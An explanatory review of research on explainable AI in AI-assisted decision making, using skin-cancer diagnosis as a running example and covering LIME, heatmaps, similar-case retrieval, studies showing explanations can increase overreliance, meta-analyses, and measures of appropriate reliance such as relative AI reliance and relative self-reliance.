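# How explainable AI turned from justifying recommendations to supporting appropriate reliance

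## Advice, explanation and the person who decides

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that studies how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most present-day systems are hard to explain because engineers train them on examples rather than writing them rule by rule. Training produces a mass of numerical settings, and nobody can simply read a reason from them. People still take advice from such systems on matters such as loans and diagnoses. In the late 2010s, many researchers expected that attaching an explanation to each piece of advice would help people catch the system's mistakes. Experiments from about 2020 onwards produced largely disappointing results, and researchers have since disagreed about what to try instead.

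### The decision

In AI-assisted decision making, a system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. Researchers had long studied the same arrangement among people, with a "judge" who hears from an "advisor" and chooses what to do with the advice (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). The AI system now has the advisor's role. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls the usual form of AI assistance recommendation-driven support, in which the system gives an answer and may explain why it is right.

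A dermatologist who finds a dark spot on a patient's back may photograph it through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens, to help identify it. A widely used image collection sorts such spots into seven categories, including melanoma (which causes most skin cancer deaths), basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and the nevus, an ordinary mole. A classifier trained on those images outputs one of the seven categories, perhaps with a probability, and the dermatologist then decides whether to cut the spot out. Missing a melanoma can be fatal, but false alarms lead to needless surgery, and even experts remove five benign lesions for every melanoma, according to *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023). A 2024 review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, describes a clinician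 working with an AI system as the most likely clinical use of AI in dermatology, since fully automated diagnosis raises ethical and legal concerns.

Tschandl and colleagues studied this decision in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). Their 302 participants came from 41 countries, and just over half were board-certified dermatologists. Each diagnosed batches of images alone and then again with support from a neural network. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network gave a probability for each of the seven diagnostic categories. A single figure for the chance of malignancy did not help participants choose among the seven. Asking for a diagnosis before and after the advice also shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind. If people see the recommendation straight away, their agreement may only mean that they would have given the same answer anyway.

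An AI system can also recommend something other than the most probable answer. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) analysed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The system was highly sensitive to skin cancer, but the laboratory later confirmed the diagnosis it gave dermatologists in only 28.6% of cases. Poor photographs may partly explain this, and so may deliberate caution. For example, the system may label a lesion "melanoma" when it has a 95% chance of being a mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma, so that it misses fewer cancers. A dermatologist who sees only the label cannot tell such a precaution from a confident finding, so she might want an explanation.

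### Four kinds of explanation

Feature importance shows how much each part of the input counted towards the output. The best-known general method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain the label on our lesion, LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of melanoma. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the original. The weights are the explanation: a patch with a large positive weight pushed the output towards melanoma. Formally, LIME searches for the simple model $g$ that attains

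$$\min_{g \in G} \; \big[\, U_x(g) + C(g) \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the case and $G$ is a family of simple models. $U_x(g)$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the classifier's output on inputs near $x$, with the nearest inputs counting most, and $C(g)$ penalizes complexity. The resulting model approximates the classifier around this one lesion and may be quite wrong about others.

On an image, feature importance usually takes the form of a heatmap laid over the lesion. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a heatmap shows which pixels were influential but not why. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of the lesion, a dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma there will assume that the classifier used it. But the same region may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark,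 which the classifier may have used instead because such marks happened to appear with melanoma in the training images. Some heatmaps also change substantially after small alterations to the image, according to a 2026 review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*.

Other systems show the dermatologist similar past cases. In the one built by Gassner's group, a neural network converts each photograph into a list of 1,792 numbers, and the program ranks stored images by how closely their lists match that of the new lesion. The dermatologist sees the six closest matches, each with its known diagnosis. Nine readers at a Zurich clinic reached 84% accuracy with this help, against 62% without it, although they had diagnosed the same images (in another orientation) shortly before. Tschandl and colleagues tested another version on their much larger group and found no gain.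 Their participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, against 4.6 seconds with the table of probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as time went on. The two systems differed in design, so the results do not strictly conflict, but the favourable one rests on only nine readers. Showing similar cases is also not clearly different from making a recommendation, since six images all labelled "melanoma" amount to one.

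A counterfactual explanation shows what would have changed the classifier's answer. For the lesion, it would be a second picture, as close as possible to the first, that the same classifier labels "nevus". If the pictures differ only in how ragged the border is, the border drove the diagnosis, whereas a difference only in an ink mark means something has gone wrong. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most realistic picture of a mole is not necessarily the most informative one for auditing a classifier. The image should stay close to the original, and the classifier itself must assign it to the other class. Most methods produce these pictures with a separate image-generating model, so it is hard to know whether a given change reflects the classifier or the generator.

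Some systems explain their diagnoses in words. Chanda's group had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 images with established diagnostic criteria and trained a network to detect each criterion. The system outputs "melanoma" when it detects at least two melanoma criteria, then lists them ("thick reticular or branched lines", "grey patterns") and outlines where each one lies. A dermatologist can compare that with what she sees, which is more than a heatmap allows. Such systems are less common, perhaps partly because annotation takes so much work. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explanations in skin-cancer AI, of which 17 used images to explain and only eight used text built on dermatologists' own concepts.

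### What explanations were supposed to do

Ribeiro and his co-authors made the original case for explanations with the example of a doctor and a patient. A model predicts that the patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Once the doctor sees this evidence, she can use what she already knows about flu to accept or reject the prediction.

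In the most famous experiment supporting their case, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world. After seeing which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. In another experiment, laypeople compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The one with the better test score (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%) because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". Most people who saw explanations chose the better classifier,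 even though its test score was lower.

These successes are real, but the participants were judging a classifier as a whole, with time to look for a pattern across several examples. In the wolf experiment, the fault was also crude, and the students knew about faults of that kind. A dermatologist at work has one lesion in front of her and a classifier that is usually right. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a model and trusting a single prediction, and proposed explanations for both. In support of explanations, they also cited earlier evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations. In principle, though, an explanation could make people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

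For explanations to protect the patient with the dark spot, several things have to happen in turn. Suppose there is surgical ink beside an ordinary mole. This is a realistic fault: *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* (2021) cites a study in which skin markings raised classifiers' melanoma scores for moles and with them the number of false alarms. The system outputs "melanoma" and the heatmap glows over the ink. The dermatologist must now

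- read the explanation, and not merely register that there is one;
- judge whether what it shows is a good reason for the diagnosis;
- notice that ink is no sign of cancer;
- reject the advice and go by her own diagnosis.

If any of these steps fails, the explanation does not help her. She may be too busy to read it. The classifier may have relied on the mole and still been wrong, in which case the heatmap covers the mole and looks sensible. Or she may see the ink, feel uneasy and defer to the classifier anyway. The steps also assume that the heatmap is faithful to the classifier.

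Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) observed in *To Trust or to Think* that most designs of the time assumed people would analyze each explanation and use it to separate plausible suggestions from faulty ones. They thought this assumption was probably false, because checking every explanation takes effort and people may prefer to form a general impression of how competent the system is and act on that.

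### Relying too much and too little

Overreliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A dermatologist overrelies on a classifier if she removes a harmless mole because it was labelled a melanoma, and underrelies if she dismisses a correct warning. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 classed the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures.

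Tschandl's group showed how easily overreliance occurs. They altered the network's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The participants in this part of the study had gained a median of 9.5% in accuracy with the unaltered advice, but lost 6.3% with the altered advice. People at every level of experience were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years.

Researchers usually attribute overreliance to automation bias, the tendency to take an answer as correct because a machine produced it. They attribute under-reliance to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject from a machine what one would have accepted from another person. The term comes from work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015. Past errors by the system can trigger this aversion, as can overconfidence in one's own ability. Neither concept explains much about how a person thinks at the moment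 of decision, so many researchers use dual-process theory for that.

Dual-process theory divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, habitual and based on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate and which people use sparingly because it takes effort. A dermatologist who glances at "melanoma", sees that there is some explanation and agrees has used System 1, whereas the chain of steps above needs System 2. Miller cautions against concluding that good support should suppress fast thinking. Experts' intuition often produces better or quicker decisions than step-by-step reasoning, and he cites a study of gastroenterologists in which intuition clearly did better. He adds that many of the familiar biases shrink when people can practise a task and get feedback, and that the experiments showing neglect of explanations mostly used laypeople with little at stake. Buçinca's group,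 who favour prompting people to think, also count pattern recognition as part of expertise, though they note that experts make mistakes by relying on it too. The skin-lesion data give Miller some support. Tschandl and his co-authors used speed as their measure of confidence, and experts who answered quickly were usually right and gained nothing from the advice. However, experts probably also answered faster when the lesions were easier, so this doesn't prove that speed helped.

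Trust is still not a good target in itself. It is an attitude, whereas reliance is an action, so an explanation can increase trust without improving decisions. When Chanda and colleagues added their written rationales to plain AI advice, 116 clinicians reported 17.5% more trust in the advice, but their accuracy only went from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 follow-up with 76 dermatologists, did find an improvement in accuracy over plain AI, of 2.8 percentage points.

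Researchers have therefore set two other goals. Appropriate reliance means following advice when one should and rejecting it when one should not, though views differ on what "should" requires. Complementary performance is a demanding standard under which person and system together must do better than either does alone. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with an accuracy of 0.69 on their own and 0.80 with the help of an AI model called PanDerm, which scored 0.81 by itself.

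## The finding that explanations make people accept wrong advice too

By 2020, several experiments seemed to have shown that explanations improve decisions. People who got AI advice with an explanation did better than people who worked alone, whether they were spotting fake hotel reviews or estimating apartment prices. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at these experiments again and noticed that the AI would have done better still with no person involved. Three of the studies in their review show the pattern:

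| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting whether someone has a high income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error in dollars) | 331,000 | 200,000 | 232,000 |

In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people alone did barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation. Someone who copied the AI on a random two thirds of the reviews and used their own judgement on the rest would score about 75%, roughly what the participants scored. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had already noticed that the explanations in this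 experiment made participants more willing to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

Bansal's group suggested two reasons why the teams never beat the AI. When an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, they may also be wrong in nearly every case it gets wrong, so they cannot correct it. The design of an experiment can also push people towards a simple rule such as always trusting the AI. A fairer test needs an AI about as accurate as its users. Copying it then does not make them more accurate, and they can beat it only by accepting its right answers more readily than its wrong ones.

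### An AI no better than its users

To run that test, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of these, 566 judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, 552 did the same with book reviews, and 508 answered logical-reasoning practice questions for the American law-school admission test, each with four possible answers. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition.

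In a preliminary study, people working unaided scored 87% on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The researchers therefore chose 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI, a language model trained to classify reviews, scored 84%. On the 20 law questions, a similar model scored 65% and people scored 67%.

Some participants worked without the AI. Everyone else saw its recommendation and its confidence (the probability that it gave to its own answer), together with one of the following:

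- no explanation;
- an explanation of the recommended answer;
- explanations of the two most probable answers;
- an adaptive mix, which explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words that LIME had picked out as influential. Participants in an extra condition saw phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand, in case LIME's choices were poor. For the law questions, no automatic method gave reasonable explanations, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer. The arguments for correct answers came from a preparation book. For wrong answers, the researcher made up arguments of the same tone and length.

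Participants learned after each item whether their answer was right. They earned a small amount for every correct answer, and on the reviews they earned a larger bonus for overall accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI because it scored 84%.

People achieved complementary performance on all three tasks with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. On the beer reviews, people scored 0.82 alone and the AI scored 0.84, but people who saw both pieces of information scored 0.89. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 0.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or the law questions either. The adaptive mix did no better, even with hand-picked phrases. Participants seemed to like those phrases, though. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them rated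 the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score.

The confidence score was hard to improve on because it already gave good warning of the AI's mistakes. The AI misjudged eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of those eight were in the half on which it was less confident. The highlights only pointed to words that participants could already read. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed the data on reviews and found that the explanations added little information about the right answer beyond what people already had.

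### What the average concealed

Explanations did change people's decisions, though this doesn't show in the overall scores. Bansal and colleagues separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Earlier research had found that explanations can increase people's stated trust even when the explanation is wrong, but this experiment measured their decisions.

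A little algebra shows how an average can conceal so much. Suppose that a task has two possible answers and that the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases. If people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, the accuracy of their final decisions is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Here $b$ is the rate of overreliance. With $p = 0.84$, each extra percentage point of $a$ adds 0.84 points to accuracy, and each extra point of $b$ subtracts 0.16. Overreliance can therefore rise by about five points for every point gained in accepting correct advice before average accuracy falls. With a better AI, overreliance can rise even more without lowering the average, and at 95% accuracy the ratio is 19 to one.

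The formula also fits the hotel reviews. If explanations lead people to accept an extra ten percentage points of all advice, right or wrong, and the AI is 87% accurate, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

Bansal's group gave an example of how highlighted words could lead someone to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a review opens warmly and ends badly. If the AI labels it positive and highlights the first sentence, a participant may stop reading there and miss the ending. In their pilot study, explaining both answers reduced this problem, presumably because the second set of highlights drew attention to the other side. The adaptive mix was based on this idea and partly worked. When the AI was unsure, people who saw both sides agreed with it less often. But doubting the AI did not give them the right answer, and they still had to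 catch the mistakes it made with high confidence.

Participants' own accounts suggest that few used the explanations as the designers hoped. The researchers coded 409 descriptions of how people had used the AI. In these, 138 participants mentioned using the explanation and 29 said it helped them skim the text, but only 17 described using it to check the AI's reasoning. Participants volunteered these details, so the true numbers may be higher. Still, the counts fit the suspicion of Buçinca's group that people do not analyze each explanation on its merits.

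The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues noted that most of the AI's mistakes in this set were on reviews that most people found easy. Participants may have seen it fail on something obvious and learned to rely on it less. One reported following its advice for a few rounds and giving up after two wrong answers. About 30% of participants on this task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on the beer reviews and 11% on the law questions.

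This plausibly explains why explanations did no harm on the book reviews, but it doesn't fully explain why they helped, because people who saw only a confidence score met the same obvious mistakes and received the same feedback. Perhaps a highlight on the wrong phrase made those mistakes even more obvious. Bansal's group cautioned that other differences between the tasks could be responsible.

The split between right and wrong advice also rests on few mistakes. Everyone on a given task saw the same items, so all the evidence about wrong advice comes from eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven law questions. Recruiting more people would not show whether a different 23 mistakes would have had the same effect. The pilot study adds some support because it found the same split on beer reviews with a different and much simpler classifier. The law questions were a harder test than the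 reviews because a researcher deliberately wrote a reasonable-sounding argument for every wrong answer, so people who were persuaded were not necessarily careless.

### Income predictions and apartment prices

Two of the studies in Bansal's review were designed to test whether people can tell when to follow a model. In one, Zhang and her co-authors asked people to predict from 1994 American census records whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and made their own prediction. In most versions of the task, they then saw the AI's prediction and could switch to it.

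The first of their two experiments tested confidence scores on 72 people. Without the scores, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the scores, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80%. Participants' trust was better calibrated, but their final accuracy did not improve. They already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and when its confidence was low, their own predictions were no better than the AI's, so overriding it did not help.

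The second experiment replaced the confidence score with feature importance, drawn as a bar for each fact. Zhang and colleagues thought the bars might indirectly reveal uncertainty and make people more cautious, because no fact would stand out in a doubtful case. But people switched at about the same rate however confident the AI was, just as they did when they saw only a prediction, and their accuracy did not improve.

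However, only nine people saw the bars, and the comparison groups were just as small. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate benefit, and it also gives no evidence that explanations increase overreliance, since the bars didn't noticeably change how often people switched. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar null result after comparing people who had no AI, its predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations did not add to that benefit.

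The apartment study was far larger, with 3,800 people across four experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the results in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others used a black box that showed only a price. The researchers chose the apartments and weights to make every version give essentially the same prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

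Showing the weights did help people understand the model. Those who saw the clear, two-feature version were best at predicting its prices. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by adopting the model's price.

The last apartment in the series had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and did not adjust for the low number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. The weights showed the reason for the mistake, but people who could see them corrected the price less than people who saw only a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. Here the advice itself also did harm, since even people with the black box gave higher estimates for the unusual apartments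 than people with no model.

The last two experiments suggest why the weights made things worse. In the third, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model and then had the chance to revise. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the model's price. The measure is 1 for someone who adopts the model's price and 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to it. The measure hardly differed between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. However, people with a clear model were better at correcting the mistake than in the first two experiments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of the clear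 model essentially disappeared.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors concluded that the weights had overloaded people, who then missed the extra bathrooms. This is a different problem from being persuaded by a bad argument, since a list of weights contains no argument. The warm opening of a beer review may have similarly drawn attention to one part of the case and away from the rest. If so, a more honest or accurate explanation would not necessarily reduce overreliance. The apartment study shares a weakness with Bansal's, in that it tested large mistakes on only two apartments, and its clearest result comes from one the researchers invented.

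### How general is the finding?

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers first convert each result into a standardized mean difference,

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of two groups and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect. Hedges' $g$ is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

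Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found nine usable articles among 393 records. They counted each experimental condition as a separate study. Across 33 such studies with 5,083 participants, people with explained AI advice did better than people on their own, with an effect size of 0.59. But as in the early experiments, the benefit could come entirely from the advice.

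To isolate the effect of explanations, Schemmer's group compared explained advice with unexplained advice. Only 11 studies with 999 observations allowed this comparison, and the difference was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The average effect may therefore be zero, slightly harmful or modestly helpful. The group also estimated that the true effect in a new study might fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could plausibly do considerable harm in one setting and considerable good in another. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the good results come from tasks where an explanation lets people check the answer.

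The figure of 0.07 does not include the experiment by Bansal's group. Schemmer and colleagues classed a confidence score as a kind of explanation, and every recommendation Bansal's participants saw came with one, so the experiment's data could contribute only to the comparison with people working alone. Neither study found a clear benefit from adding explanations, either to a bare recommendation (Schemmer) or to one with a confidence score (Bansal).

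Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, drew on three times as many articles. His comparison of explained and unexplained advice covers 7,706 participants and finds that explanations add a small gain in performance. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the pooled figure. Both meta-analyses cover only classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed answers. For these tasks, explanations now seem to help slightly on average, rather than not at all.

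*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), another meta-analysis that often comes up in this discussion, does not isolate the effect of explanations. It pooled 370 effect sizes from just over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination beat people alone by an effect size of 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

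A shortfall of this kind can come from underreliance as well as overreliance. If the AI performs better than the person, every correct recommendation the person rejects also lowers the team's performance relative to the AI's. The result of Vaccaro and colleagues is good evidence that complementary performance is rare, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from accepting bad advice and how much from ignoring good advice.

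Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find the experiments and extract the numbers, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, based on the 171 effect sizes for which the experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. So newer and more capable systems have not removed the shortfall.

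They also found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. This finding, which at first seems to contradict the earlier results, comes from comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks and participants. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also measured the gain against people working alone, the measure that made the explanations for hotel reviews look so successful. The same result would appear if explanations simply made people accept more advice from a system that usually outperforms them.

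These pooled figures cannot show whether explanations increase overreliance, because they combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Only the smaller number of experiments that separate the two can show that. Overreliance can also change independently of average accuracy, and experiments have found every combination of results. The nine people who saw Zhang's bars did not become more accurate or rely on the AI noticeably more. Bansal's participants did not become more accurate either, but they accepted more wrong answers on two of the three tasks.

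In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate but also increased overreliance, because participants followed the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. They became no better at telling the difference. Judged by accuracy alone, these explanations were a success, and they might be one for an AI that is usually right, provided that its mistakes don't do much more harm than its correct advice does good.

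Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which feature importance led people to adopt more of the AI's correct advice, while they still overrode its incorrect advice as often as before.

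## What appropriate reliance and complementary performance mean

In the used-car study, explanations raised people's scores on one common measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one of Mishra and colleagues' comparisons and by 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). Whether this reliance counts as "appropriate" depends on the definition, and researchers have used several.

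### An idea from research on automation

The foundational work is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004). They treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argued that people should trust a system only as far as its abilities justify. People can rely on advice without trusting its source, as when a customer distrusts a bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option.

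Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that Lee and See never defined appropriate reliance and only gave examples of its opposite, the misuse and disuse that Parasuraman and Riley had described. Later automation researchers defined it by its results. Wang and colleagues (2008) thought it would be appropriate for a person who is right half the time to always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. Talone (2019) defined appropriate reliance as the pattern of behaviour most likely to produce the best team performance.

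Researchers in explainable AI mostly judged each case separately instead. By their definition, following a correct recommendation is appropriate and following an incorrect one is inappropriate. The person who always follows the 99% machine relies on it perfectly by Wang's definition, but by theirs she overrelies once in every hundred decisions.

Talone's distinction between random and systematic errors helps explain when each approach makes sense. If nobody can recognise a pattern in the machine's errors, it is best to follow whichever is more accurate overall, the person or the machine. If the errors follow a pattern, as when a classifier raises false alarms over surgical ink, a person may be able to spot them and do better by judging each case.

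### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose a dermatologist classifies 100 lesions as melanoma or harmless. After each answer, she sees an AI classifier's answer and may change her own. Both are right about 60 lesions and both are wrong about eight. Only the classifier is right about 20, and only the dermatologist is right about 12. She is 72% accurate on her own, and the classifier is 80% accurate.

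She and the classifier disagree about 32 lesions. She switches to its answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 12 where it is wrong. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Hers is 89%, but 68 of those 89 answers matched before she saw any advice. Switching excludes such answers by measuring the share of initial disagreements in which a person adopts the advice. She did so in 21 of 32, or 66%. The weight of advice, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh's group used for apartment prices, measures how far someone moves towards the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is the only one of the three measures that also works for numerical estimates.

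None of these measures depends on the right answer. A person who moves halfway towards a good price and halfway towards a terrible one has a weight of advice of 0.5 both times. The dermatologist could also have had the same 89% agreement and 66% switching with very different final accuracy. If she had switched in all 20 cases where the classifier was right and in only one where it was wrong, her accuracy would have been 91%. If she had switched in nine of those 20 and in all 12 where it was wrong, it would have been 69%.

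### Two ratios

Schemmer and his co-authors proposed two measures that do depend on who was right. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong:

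$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

A perfect score on both is 1. The dermatologist's relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 6/12, or 0.50.

Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for asking what the person thought first. It is worse for an AI to lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis than to fail to correct a mistake she would have made anyway.

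Now suppose the classifier also gives an explanation that the dermatologist finds persuasive. She switches to its answer in 19 of the 20 cases where only the classifier is right, but she keeps her own answer in just three of the 12 where only she is right.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Correct at the end, no explanation | Correct at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
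| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 82 |

Her relative AI reliance rises to 0.95 and her relative self-reliance falls to 0.25. She now gives up nine correct diagnoses for wrong ones, up from six. Her overreliance has increased, yet her accuracy has risen from 81% to 82%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain the arithmetic behind such results for tasks with two possible answers. Each time a person overrides a wrong recommendation, the team gets one more case right than the AI alone would have, and each time she overrides a right one, it gets one fewer. The team therefore beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Without the explanation, the dermatologist overrode the classifier 11 times and was right six times, so she finished one case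 ahead of it. With the explanation, she overrode it four times and was right three times, so she finished two cases ahead.

The same arithmetic limits how often a person can override an AI and still outperform it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she must accept more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it, however well she chooses which to override. Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will not beat it on average.

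The explanation would have lowered the dermatologist's accuracy instead of raising it if the set of lesions had been slightly different. Suppose that she and the classifier are both right about 52 lesions, only the classifier is right about 20, only she is right about 20, and neither is right about eight. Each is now 72% accurate alone. If her two ratios change as before, she still gains four cases where only the classifier is right (19 of 20, up from 15), but she loses five where only she is right (five of 20, down from ten). Her accuracy falls from 77% to 76%. This change in behaviour raises accuracy only if there are more than 1.25 times as many cases in which only the AI is right as cases in which only the person is. The ratios describe her behaviour, but working out its effect on accuracy also requires knowing the mix of cases.

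Accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally serious. In the original example, the explanation led her to correct four more errors and make three new ones. If the four were false alarms and the three were missed melanomas, her patients would be worse off at 82% accuracy than at 81%.

Schemmer's group thought the minimum ratios for appropriate reliance should depend on the task, and for their own study they chose complementary performance as the threshold. By that standard, the dermatologist relies on the classifier appropriately with or without the explanation, on either set of lesions. Yet with the explanation she abandons three-quarters of her correct diagnoses that differ from the classifier's. The ratios are more useful than the threshold because they show this behaviour, which a yes-or-no verdict leaves out.

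### The ratios in an experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Half of the participants also saw words that LIME had highlighted. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which gave them far more evidence about how people respond to wrong advice than most earlier experiments had.

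Relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% without highlights to 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them). Compared with people's first answers, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points after advice without highlights and rose by 2.5 points after advice with them. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

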